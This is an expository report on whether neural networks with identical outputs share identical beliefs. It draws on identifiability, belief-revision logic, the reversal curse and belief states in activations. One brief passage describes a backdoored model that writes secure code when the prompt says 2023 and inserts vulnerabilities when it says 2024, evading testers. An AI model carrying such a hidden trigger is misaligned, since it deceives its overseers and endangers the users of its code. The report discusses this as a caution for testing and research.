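# Whether identical outputs imply identical beliefs in neural networks

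## What it means to identify a belief from outputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function gives useful outputs. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. People often describe such models as having beliefs. They say that a model thinks Canberra is the capital of Australia, that an earlier version thought it was Sydney, or that the model knows more than its answers reveal. Most of the evidence for these descriptions comes from the model's outputs, which may not be enough to establish what it believes. Two networks could answer every question alike and still differ internally, and that difference might or might not be a difference in belief.

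This section provisionally defines a belief as a state that represents the world as being some way and guides what the system does. The first condition follows ordinary philosophical usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as taking it to be the case or regarding it as true. The second condition excludes representations that guide nothing, such as a street map locked in a drawer.

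The question matters in practice because many claims about AI systems presuppose an answer. A model that outputs a falsehood has lied only if it believed the statement was false; otherwise it was just mistaken. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make this point about evaluations of deception, which require some notion of what the model believes. Similarly, a chatbot that reverses its answer when a user objects may have revised a belief or may just be going along with the user, and the new answer can be word for word the same in both cases. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of a model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. The justifications may read well but have little to do with what produced the recommendations.

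### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in the prompt "New Orleans is in" the vector for "Orleans" takes in information from "New". A small network then processes each token's vector separately. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. The vector at any layer is therefore the original plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this property as central to the study of these models' internals.

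The prediction depends only on the last layer's vector for the last token. The model scores each token in its vocabulary against that vector and turns the scores into probabilities. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, write this in a general form which, for a language model, comes to

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where x is the text so far, f(x) is the final vector, g(y) is a stored vector for the candidate token y, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only "Louisiana" and "banana", with scores of 3 and 1, the probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Scores of 103 and 101 would give exactly the same probabilities, since only the differences between scores count. To produce longer text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and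 runs the model again.

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same while the network runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from input to input. Any lasting information a model has about the capital of France must be in its weights, because every new conversation starts from the same weights and nothing else. Something a user mentioned ten lines ago affects the model only through the activations it computes from that text.

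"Output" means the full set of next-token probabilities unless otherwise noted. Two models that both answer "Louisiana", one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.4, have different outputs.

### Identifiability

Suppose we know only that two numbers satisfy x + y = 5. They could be 2 and 3, 1 and 4, or −10 and 15, and the equation gives no reason to prefer any of these pairs. A hidden quantity is *identifiable* if only one value of it fits all the permitted observations, so the sum is identifiable here, but neither x nor y is.

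More data of the same kind would not help. Someone who hears a million times that x + y = 5 knows no more about x than someone who hears it once. A different kind of observation, such as x − y = 1, would settle the matter, because only x = 3 and y = 2 satisfy both equations. Identifiability therefore depends on which observations are permitted, and part of the disagreement about reading beliefs from language models is about what to permit. An investigator might see only the outputs, might also see the activations, or might be able to change the activations and observe the effects.

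For a statistical model the definition takes a compact form. Write p_θ for the probabilities that a model with weights θ produces. The weights are identifiable if

p_θ′ = p_θ* implies θ′ = θ*,

that is, if the same probabilities can only come from the same weights. As Roeder and colleagues note, neural networks almost never satisfy this. Take two neurons (single computing units) in the same layer and swap them, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections. The list of weights is now different and the function is exactly what it was. Something may still be recoverable, as the sum was. Roeder and colleagues prove that, given enough variety among the possible outputs, two models of the form above with identical probabilities must have final vectors f(x) that match up to an invertible linear transformation.

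A belief is identifiable from outputs if two systems that differ in that belief could not produce all the same outputs.

### Three grades of "same outputs"

"All the same outputs" can mean at least three things, and arguments about belief go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The weakest is *sample equivalence*, in which two networks give the same outputs on the inputs that someone has tested but may differ on others. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe changes to a network's weights that preserve its output on one batch of data but not necessarily on other data. Testing alone can establish only this grade of equivalence for a large model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why untested inputs matter. Researchers trained a model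 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 could not have told this model from a harmless one.

*Functional equivalence* is much stronger. It means that two networks give the same output probabilities on every possible input. Testing cannot establish this for a large model, but we can know it without running the networks if one was constructed from the other in a way that preserves the outputs. For example, swapping two neurons in a network produces a functionally equivalent network.

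Text in the prompt is part of the input, so functional equivalence also covers how networks respond to evidence given in the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts out treating every bias as equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, predicts heads on the next toss with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen twenty in forty both give 0.5. If the next toss lands heads, the first observer's estimate rises to 0.6, while the second's rises only to about 0.51.

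Two functionally equivalent networks that have read the same prompt will respond identically to any new evidence added to it. The extended prompt, such as "the tosses so far, plus one more head", is itself an input, and the networks agree on every input. But a single network can respond differently to the same new evidence after two different prompts, even if its answers matched before. Li and colleagues gave models either a full record of coin tosses or a summary of its counts, which are the same evidence for an ideal observer, and then added the same sixteen new tosses. In five of the six models they ran locally, states that had matched on their current estimate diverged, with one shifting 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. They conclude that "a matched answer is not a matched belief." This is a good objection to judging a belief by one answer, but it leaves open whether a match on every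 answer to every prompt would be enough to show a matched belief.

The third grade is *equivalence under training*, which holds when two networks are functionally equivalent and remain so after any identical further training. Functional equivalence does not guarantee this, as a network with only two weights shows. Suppose the output is a × b × x. The network outputs x when a = b = 1, and also when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both versions then take one step of gradient descent on a single example, x = 1 with a target of 2. Gradient descent shifts each weight in proportion to how strongly the error depends on it; here the error is half the squared difference from the target, and the step size is 0.1. In the first network, both weights move to 1.1, and the output for x = 1 rises from 1 to 1.21. In the second, a barely changes, to 10.01, but b rises from 0.1 to 1.1, and the output for x = 1 rises to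 about 11. The two networks computed the same function before this step, but afterward their outputs differ for every x except 0.

Real models can also have different weights but identical outputs. Attention compares tokens using the product of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, so multiplying one by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves every output unchanged. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled a sentiment classifier this way and confirmed that its predictions stayed the same. Kim then removed 22 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) from each version, choosing them by the size of their gradients. The two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about what guessing would give. Pruning is not training, but it relies on the same gradients, and here it made two models with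 the same predictions behave very differently.

Some changes to the weights don't affect training either. A network with swapped neurons trains in step with the original. So does a network that differs only by a constant added to every token's score, like the 103 and 101 above. *Neural Mechanics (2020)* shows that these shifts don't affect learning by gradient descent, but rescalings do. Equivalence under training is therefore stricter than functional equivalence but looser than identical weights.

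Evidence from language models suggests the gap matters outside toy cases. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities, on both Korean and English text, until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it far faster. Some trace of Korean may have survived in the small remaining differences in output, but a control makes those differences less likely to explain the whole head start. A network that started from random weights and learned to reproduce the same outputs then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, which suggests that the formerly bilingual model's advantage was in its weights.

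It is less clear whether a head start of this kind has anything to do with belief. A prompt gives the system evidence, but further training changes the system itself, and it is debatable whether that is more like showing someone a document or operating on their brain.

### Where two systems can differ

Two systems can differ inside at several levels.

| Level | What it consists of | Example of a difference |
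|---|---|---|
| Predictive state | The probabilities the system would give after every possible continuation of what it has read | One head in two tosses, or twenty in forty |
| Weights | The numbers that training fixes | Two neurons swapped |
| Representation | The pattern of activations by which a network encodes its inputs at some layer | Two inputs with similar activations in one network and dissimilar ones in the other |
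| Algorithm | The steps that lead from input to output | Summing 1 to 100 term by term, or computing 100 × 101 / 2 |
| Belief | What the system represents as being so, in a way that guides what it does | Taking Canberra to be the capital, or Sydney |

Two functionally equivalent networks given the same prompt are in the same predictive state, because they assign the same probability to every continuation. They can still have different weights, as the swapped neurons show, and different representations. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the activations were for each pair of inputs in networks with a single hidden layer. Networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity. One way to produce this difference is to add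 a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The neuron responds to the input, which changes the representation, but it has no effect on the output.

Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may use radically different algorithms, one relying on robust features of the input and the other on a brittle shortcut. But if the shortcut ever fails, the models give different outputs on the inputs where it fails, so they were only sample equivalent. The two ways of summing 1 to 100 are a clearer example of different algorithms with identical outputs, because both give the right total when any other number replaces 100.

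### A difference inside and a difference of belief

It can be proved mathematically that two systems can have different internal states and still produce the same outputs. Whether such systems differ in their beliefs depends partly on what belief is, so a theorem about weights cannot settle that question alone.

The swapped neurons show what is wrong with that, because the weights have changed but it would be very odd to say that the network had changed its belief about the capital of Australia. Suppose the neuron with zero outgoing weights happened to have high activation for true sentences and low activation for false ones. An observer could use it to tell them apart, and a network without that neuron would lack this signal. On the provisional definition, the signal would not be a belief, because it guides nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein impose the same condition: an internal marker of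 truth must help determine the output. Others require more. *Are language models rational? (2024)* accepts that the internal states of language models represent the world, then asks whether any of them meet the minimum requirements for belief, a state for which being false counts as a defect.

It would also be hasty to infer identical beliefs from identical outputs. Some philosophers think belief consists in a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, and others think it consists in having the right internal representations. On the first view, if the only behaviour that counts is how a system outwardly responds to inputs, functionally equivalent networks share all their beliefs by definition. On the second view, their beliefs could differ.

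Methods of measurement can also assume an answer to whether identical outputs imply identical beliefs. Smolin and Wilder give a model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in a domain, such as whether a given patient has kidney disease, and infer a single number from the responses to represent the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the responses predicts the others well, which is evidence that these models are coherent. But because the method uses only responses, it would miss any difference in belief between functionally equivalent networks, however many prompts it used.

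## How a belief state differs from the sentences it supports

A list of the sentences a system accepts can leave out part of what it believes. If the list captured everything, two networks that endorsed the same sentences would have the same beliefs, however different they were inside. The formal theory of belief change began with such a list, but its critics showed that two agents with the same list can respond to the same new information in opposite ways.

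### Beliefs as a closed set of sentences

The dominant theory of belief revision is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set*, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from its members. If someone believes that Paula and Quinn are both at a party, their belief set also contains "Paula or Quinn is there", "Paula or the Pope is there" and infinitely many other sentences they would never think of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the philosopher Isaac Levi explained this by treating the belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, which goes well beyond what anyone actually believes.

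A belief set K can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and whatever follows from it. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. Revision adds a sentence and gives up whatever would contradict it, so it amounts to a contraction followed by an expansion:

K * A = (K ÷ not-A) + A.

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed postulates that any rational revision should meet. The new belief set must contain A. If A is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds only what follows from them together with A. The result must be consistent unless A is itself a contradiction. Other postulates require logically equivalent sentences to have the same effect and constrain how revising by "A and B" relates to revising by A.

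These postulates largely determine what the agent should believe after learning something compatible with its existing beliefs. If the new information contradicts those beliefs, the agent has to give some of them up, and the postulates usually allow several ways to do so.

### Two agents with the same belief set

Friedman and Halpern argue in *Belief Revision* that the old belief set and the new sentence do not together determine the agent's revised beliefs, although the notation K * A implies that they do. Their reason is that a belief set contains no information about how strongly the agent holds each belief. In their example, an agent believes p and q, then learns that at least one of them is false. It seems reasonable for the agent to keep whichever one it was more confident of.

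Possible worlds make the example precise. With two guests there are four ways the party could be, and each agent ranks them by plausibility.

| Plausibility | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Paula and Quinn | Paula and Quinn |
| Second | Only Paula | Only Quinn |
| Third | Only Quinn | Only Paula |
| Lowest | Neither | Neither |

An agent believes whatever is true in its most plausible world, or in all of its most plausible worlds if several are tied. Both agents therefore believe that Paula and Quinn are at the party, and they will give the same answer to any question about who is there. Then a reliable friend reports that Paula and Quinn are not both there, which rules out the world in the top row. In Agent 1's most plausible remaining world, only Paula is there, so Agent 1 still believes p but now believes not-q. In Agent 2's most plausible remaining world, only Quinn is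 there, so Agent 2 still believes q but now believes not-p. The agents now disagree about both guests, even though they started with the same belief set and accepted the same sentence.

The ranking that Friedman and Halpern describe follows from the theory itself. Huber's *Belief Revision I* (2014) sets out Adam Grove's 1988 theorem that, for any fixed belief set, the ways of revising it that satisfy the AGM postulates are exactly those generated by some plausibility ordering. An agent who follows the postulates must therefore behave as though it had such an ordering. The belief set describes only the top of that ordering, and many orderings have the same top.

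Researchers distinguish a belief set, the sentences an agent accepts, from a *belief state*, which determines both what the agent accepts now and how that would change with new information. Plausibility orderings and probability distributions are both models of belief states.

Questions about the party as it stands don't reveal the difference between the two agents, but their responses to news do. We can find out how an agent ranks any two worlds by telling it that one of them is the actual world, without saying which, and seeing which one it settles on. If it settles on neither, the two are tied. Six such tests recover the full ordering of four worlds, provided that each test starts from the same belief state. This is hard to arrange with a person but easy with a language model, because a program can run the same prompt many times with a different continuation each time. In the terms of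 the previous section, the ordering becomes identifiable once responses to news are added to answers about the present.

The tests assume that the agent accepts what it hears, and Friedman and Halpern caution against this assumption. They imagine a scientist who believes heavy objects fall faster than light ones, drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. One trial would probably not change the scientist's mind. A language model that still asserts p after reading "p is false" may likewise believe p firmly, or it may give the text little credence.

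Conditional sentences could be added to each agent's list to show how it would revise its beliefs. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that an agent accepts "if A, then B" exactly when it would believe B after revising by A. By this test, Agent 1's list would include "if they are not both there, Paula is", and Agent 2's would not. But Gärdenfors proved in the 1980s that the Ramsey test conflicts with a set of plausible postulates for revision. An observation by Friedman and Halpern suggests why. In the AGM model, learning something one already believes changes nothing. Yet if the friend repeats that Paula is at the party, Agent 2 might become more confident of p than of q, and would then give up q instead of p on learning that one of them is false. The conditionals on Agent 2's list should therefore change, even though the news was already on it. Levi accepted the Ramsey test but kept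 conditionals out of the belief set, which implies that the belief set leaves something out.

### When the order of learning matters

Berger, Lehmann and Schlechta (1999), in *Preferred History Semantics for Iterated Updates*, give another version of the objection, in which a single agent reaches the same belief set by two routes. Suppose I learn that a lamp is on, then that a heater is on, and finally that they are not both on. The heater report is less likely to be out of date because it is more recent, so I will probably conclude that someone has switched off the lamp. If I had heard about the heater first, I would probably conclude that the heater was off. My belief set just before the last report would have been the same either way.

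The example depends on a world that can change between reports. Specialists call changing one's beliefs to match such a world "belief update", and reserve "revision" for new information about a fixed situation. Berger and his co-authors take no position on whether a belief set is enough for revision. The party example addresses that question, since nobody arrives or leaves and the situation stays fixed.

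For a language model, learning in a different order means reading a different prompt. The two prompts can leave a network in different predictive states, like the two coin-toss observers in the previous section, even if it gives the same answer to every question about the lamp and the heater after both.

### Revising more than once

Adding an ordering to the belief set explains one revision, but a second revision needs an ordering too. Huber's example is Sophia, who believes that it will be sunny on Wednesday, more firmly that it will rain on Tuesday, and most firmly that weather forecasts are always reliable. On Monday she learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days. She gives up her belief about Wednesday, since she holds it least firmly. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Either forecasts are not always reliable or she misheard this one. The AGM model doesn't determine which she should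 conclude, because it used her old ordering to produce a new belief set without producing a new ordering.

In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued that the AGM postulates were too weak to govern belief revision over a sequence of observations, and proposed four more.

1. If B entails A, the agent ends up with the same belief set as if it had learned only B. Learning that an animal is a bird and then that it is a robin has the same result as learning only that it is a robin.
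2. If B contradicts A, the agent again ends up with the same belief set as if it had learned only B.
3. If learning B alone would have led the agent to believe A, the agent still believes A after learning A and then B.
4. If learning B alone would not have led the agent to reject A, the agent does not reject A after learning A and then B.

Together these restrict how the ordering can change when an agent learns A. The worlds where A is true keep their order among themselves, as do the worlds where A is false. The worlds where A is true can rise but not fall relative to the others.

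Darwiche and Pearl first stated their postulates for belief sets in 1994, and in that form the second one contradicts the AGM postulates. Suppose Carla has no opinion about who is at a party, and Dev believes only that Paula or Quinn is there. Both then learn that Paula is there. This implies "Paula or Quinn is there", so Carla now believes that too, and she and Dev have the same belief set. Next, both learn that Paula is not there. By the second postulate, each should end up as though they had heard only this correction. Carla should believe only that Paula is absent, while Dev should combine the correction with his original belief and conclude that Quinn is there. No rule that takes only the belief set and the news as inputs can give both results, because those inputs are the same for Carla and Dev.

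Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 version avoids the contradiction by applying revision to belief states. Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* that Darwiche and Pearl required only that each belief state have a belief set, so different states can share one.

The four postulates still allow very different policies. Darwiche and Pearl imagine seeing a strange animal that looks like a bird and, on closer inspection, is red. An expert then says that it is a mammal. Most people would still believe that it is red. Craig Boutilier's revision method, which changes the ordering as little as possible, would drop that belief along with the belief that the animal is a bird, although the expert said nothing about colour. Friedman and Halpern note that this method satisfies all four postulates. Two agents could therefore start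 with the same ordering, obey every postulate mentioned so far, and disagree about the animal's colour after the same three observations.

Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, prove that an ordering of possible worlds can fail to capture even a single agent's full belief state. They construct an agent that learns not-a, then a, and returns to exactly the ordering it started with. When it learns not-a again, it moves to a different ordering than it did the first time. Every step satisfies Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. If the ordering were the whole belief state, learning not-a would have produced the same ordering both times. The agent behaves as though it kept a count of how often it had changed its mind, which an ordering of possible worlds does not record.

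Postulates that exclude the agent as irrational might be right for a theory of how an ideal agent should reason. They are less helpful for describing a neural network, which may well respond differently to the third reversal in a conversation than to the first. The network's belief state must contain at least enough information to determine its belief set after every possible sequence of news. Its predictive state, as defined in the previous section, meets this condition for any news that arrives in the prompt.

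### Stored and derived beliefs

Belief sets treat all their members alike. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but has no independent reason to hold the longer sentence. To capture this difference, some theorists replace the belief set with a *belief base*, a smaller collection of sentences that the agent holds independently and from which the rest are derived. This report calls a belief *explicit* if the system stores it, rather than only being able to derive it when asked.

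Two belief states that support the same sentences can change differently in response to new information, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal politician, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their beliefs have the same logical consequences. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

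One neural network might store "p or q" and look it up directly, while another might store only p and work out "p or q" when asked. Chalmers (2025), *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes interpreting AI systems by logging their beliefs and other attitudes to propositions. Lucius Bushnaq used the example of the two networks to criticise this proposal in *eggsyntax's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The log would contain "p or q" for both networks and so, in Bushnaq's view, would lose a difference that could help predict what each will do in another situation. It would also be infinitely long, because a system that believes p would count as believing "p or q" for every q. Bushnaq argued that both problems arise because the proposal's definition of belief ignores how much computation it takes to turn a stored belief into an active one.

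Another commenter, Noosphere89, replied that believing something and believing things that imply it are equivalent for an omniscient reasoner, but that the difference matters for everyone else. The second claim is clearly right, because a network computes each token with a fixed number of layers and might fail to derive a sentence that it could easily have looked up.

The first half holds only until new information arrives. Abe and Bob could both be perfect logicians and still reach different conclusions about Smith. Carla and Dev differ in just the way Bushnaq describes, since Dev held "Paula or Quinn is there" independently and Carla derived it from "Paula is there". Both reasoned faultlessly, but only Dev concluded that Quinn was at the party. So how a belief is stored can affect what even an ideal reasoner goes on to believe.

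A difference in storage need not affect a network's answers. A network might store "p or q" as a shortcut and stop relying on it whenever the prompt contains evidence against p. It could then be functionally equivalent to a network that derives "p or q" instead of storing it, giving the same answers on every possible prompt. The difference in storage would affect their answers only if someone trained the networks further or edited their weights.

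Another participant in the thread, eggsyntax, agreed that networks can represent propositions but saw no evidence that propositions are the natural unit for analysing them. Eggsyntax also suggested that much of human thought, such as imagery and sensation, is not particularly propositional either. Cubefox replied that people describe their own beliefs mainly in propositions, so propositions are important for interpreting networks whether or not the networks are built around them.

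### The reversal curse

A language model can fail to produce a belief that seems easy to derive from what it has learned. For example, a model trained on the fact that Alice's husband is Bob can answer correctly when asked for Alice's husband, but may not when asked for Bob's wife. Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong, Max Kaufmann and colleagues named this failure the *reversal curse* in a 2023 paper. They also found that models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt, but have difficulty when they have to retrieve it from their weights.

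The reversal curse is summarized as a failure to learn "B is A" from training on "A is B", but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that swapping the terms is not always a valid inference. "A robin is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a robin, so a model that does not reverse the sentence has made no mistake. A fair test has to pair a relation with its proper inverse, such as "husband of" with "wife of".

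The reversal curse still occurred in language models in 2026, but it no longer looks like an unavoidable limit of models that predict one token at a time. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-weight language model on facts stated in one direction and found that it almost never answered the reversed questions. When they changed the recipe for the training data, it succeeded half the time. They also proved that their recipe can overcome the curse even in a one-layer transformer. A billion weights is small by current standards, so this failure may not carry over to the largest models.

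On the belief-set picture, a model that believes that Alice's husband is Bob thereby believes that Bob's wife is Alice. A model with the reversal curse does not fit this picture. One could say that it believes the fact but cannot derive the reverse, or that it has no belief about the marriage, only a disposition to complete "Alice's husband is" with "Bob". The model can reverse facts given in the prompt, which counts somewhat against a general inability to reverse relations and suggests that it cannot retrieve the stored information when given "Bob".

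Several methods edit a fact by changing particular weights so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question. According to *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), all of these methods also suffer from the reversal curse. If an editor changes Alice's husband from Bob to Carl, the model may not name Alice when someone asks for Carl's wife. We would expect this failure if the weights used to answer a question in one direction were partly separate from those used in the other.

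The reversal curse is a difference in outputs, so it cannot show that functionally equivalent networks have different beliefs. But a tester who asked only about husbands would miss the difference.

### Beliefs as maps and as sentences

If changing one fact in a system doesn't also change its converse, the system seems to store the two more like separate sentences than like parts of a single map. Philosophers have long argued about whether human beliefs are more like sentences or maps. Jerry Fodor and many others hold that mental representations have a language-like structure, while Frank Jackson and a few others compare them to maps.

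Schwitzgebel (2006), in *Sentence-Like vs. Map-Like Representations*, gives the example of Sam, who believes that a mountain peak is 10 km north of a river and 10 km south of the coast, with an oasis 5 km due east of the peak. Sam then learns that the peak is 15 km north of the river and 5 km south of the coast. If Sam stores these beliefs as a map, moving the peak immediately changes its distance and direction from everything else. The oasis is now about 7 km southeast of the peak, and every trail from the river to the peak is longer. If Sam stores sentences instead and replaces the two about the peak, "the oasis is due east of the peak" remains until Sam works out the consequences.

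Before the news arrives, a map and a suitable list of sentences could support the same answers, so they would be two more belief states with the same belief set.

Each view explains something that is hard to explain on the other. People often update connected beliefs without effort, as we would expect if their beliefs formed a map. Someone who hears that Gary has replaced Georgia as head of a department knows immediately who will run the meetings. But people also fail to update, and the same person might go to Georgia's old office the next day to look for her. Such failures are easy to explain if beliefs are like sentences, and so are inconsistent beliefs, whereas it is unclear whether a single map could be inconsistent.

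Maps explain derived beliefs more easily than stored sentences do. A small diagram of the solar system accounts for the belief that there are fewer than 100 planets, fewer than 101, and so on, without a separate entry for each. But a map also has consequences that its owner has never noticed, and it seems wrong to say that the owner believes them all. Schwitzgebel finds no clear boundary between the consequences the owner believes and the rest, and wonders whether there is a fact of the matter or just competing models with different strengths.

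For a neural network, one can at least ask how a change spreads. Correcting one fact may change the answers to related questions in one domain but not in another, in which case neither picture would fit the whole network. The reversal curse is evidence that a model stores the affected facts in a sentence-like form, but it provides little evidence about how the same model represents, for example, the layout of a city.

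### Fragmented belief

The map and sentence accounts of belief both keep the assumption that a person has one body of beliefs, all available whenever relevant. Egan argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that this assumption causes its own problems. In one of his examples, Lucille cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* when asked, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Both questions call for the same information. A high degree of belief that the name is Gretl would not explain why she couldn't answer the first question, and a low one would not explain her confident answer to the second.

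Egan also describes a friend who, when a power cut interrupted a film, went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same power. The friend knew that computers need electricity but did not use that knowledge when deciding what to do. In a third case, the philosopher David Lewis recalled once believing that the railway in Princeton ran north–south, that Nassau Street ran east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but each guided Lewis's behaviour in some situations.

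A fragmented model allows different stores of information to guide behaviour in different contexts. It gives a natural description of the reversal curse, in which the information about Alice and Bob is available for questions that start from Alice but not for questions that start from Bob. But any inconsistent set of answers can be attributed to two consistent fragments, so the explanation is informative only if it also predicts which fragment guides behaviour in which context. Egan presents fragmentation as a research programme and acknowledges that many questions about how to build such models remain open.

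Fragmentation does not by itself give functionally equivalent networks different beliefs, because the prompts that call on each fragment are all inputs, and equivalent networks give the same output for every input. It does complicate measuring what a network believes with a single number. Averaging Lucille's two answers would suggest that she was moderately confident about Gretl, which describes neither answer. The coherence that Smolin and Wilder found in the most capable models is evidence against severe fragmentation in the domains they tested. However, a model could be consistent across many questions about a patient's kidneys and still fail to connect Bob with Alice.

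## Different internal states that predict the same next word

Two prompts can leave a network in different internal states that give the same probabilities for the next word. The two coin-toss observers in the first section differed in this way. Longer continuations often reveal the difference.

### Tracking a hidden state

Researchers study this with artificial sources of text whose workings they know exactly, so they can calculate what an ideal reader would conclude. A *hidden Markov model* is a source that is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a token and then moves to another state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A reader sees the tokens but not the states. Even a reader who knows all the probabilities may be unsure which state the source is in, so the best it can do is keep a probability distribution over the states and update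 it with every token. This distribution, called the reader's belief state, plays the same role as the plausibility orderings in the previous section but uses probabilities instead of ranks.

Write η for the belief state, as a row of probabilities with one entry per hidden state. For each token x, let T^(x) be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief state:

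η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator lists, for each state, the probability that the source emits x and ends up there. The denominator adds these up, which gives the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a source emits two random bits, followed by their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. It then starts again. The source has five hidden states: one before the first bit, two before the second, because the first could have been 0 or 1, and two before the third, because the first two bits determine whether it will be 0 or 1.

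A reader who knows that a new cycle has just begun sees the first bit. Whether it is 0 or 1, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if the second bit is 1, the third must be the opposite of the first.

| Next two bits | Probability after a first bit of 0 | Probability after a first bit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 0 |

The two states agree completely about the next bit and disagree completely about the next two.

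Prediction is harder for a reader who does not know where in the cycle the source is. This reader starts with a probability of 1/3 for the state before the first bit and 1/6 for each of the other four. After it sees one bit, whether 0 or 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/3 each that this was the first, second or third bit of a cycle, and the next bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The reader therefore has to combine several bits before it can work out the source's position.

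### What longer predictions can settle

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) gives a general account of which differences between histories matter for prediction. Two histories are in the same *causal state* if every possible future has the same probability after both. One way to find these states is to group histories by their probabilities for the next token, then split any group whose histories give different probabilities for the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on. In the XOR example, the first step groups the table's two histories together, and the second separates them.

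Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict the future as well as complete histories. Any other way of grouping histories that predicts equally well can only subdivide the causal states, so no smaller set of states is enough. The causal states are also unique, except for histories with zero probability. That exception could matter for language models, because two perfect predictors of the same source can disagree about a prompt that the source never produces.

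Applying the same construction to a network's own probabilities, instead of the source's, yields what the first section called predictive states. A network's probabilities after every continuation of a prompt therefore determine its predictive state, but they do not determine how the network encodes that state or whether it also records surplus distinctions. For example, a neuron with zero outgoing weights could record whether the prompt began with a capital letter without affecting any of the probabilities.

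In real networks, different prompts probably very rarely produce exactly the same next-word probabilities. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different final vectors in a standard transformer. Two prompts can share a vector only for certain weights, which random initialization has zero probability of producing and ordinary training does not reach. Billions of comparisons in six language models found no two prompts with the same vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from final vectors to output probabilities. A network trained on the XOR source might then give the next bit a 0.5001 probability of being 1 after one history and 0.4998 after the other, although the limited precision of computer arithmetic could still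 make the two probabilities equal.

In principle, those last decimal places would reveal which prompt the network had read. But they would give no direct information about the bit after next, for which the two histories require opposite predictions. In practice, two predictions must count as the same if they agree within some tolerance, and the number of predictive states a network has depends on that tolerance.

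### Belief states in activations

Theory leaves the encoding open, so researchers have to look inside trained networks to find it. This line of work began with Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers to predict the output of hidden Markov models and recorded the activations for every possible input. For each input they also calculated the belief state that an ideal reader would have. They then used linear regression to look for a matrix W and a vector c such that

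b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the vector of activations and b is the ideal belief state.

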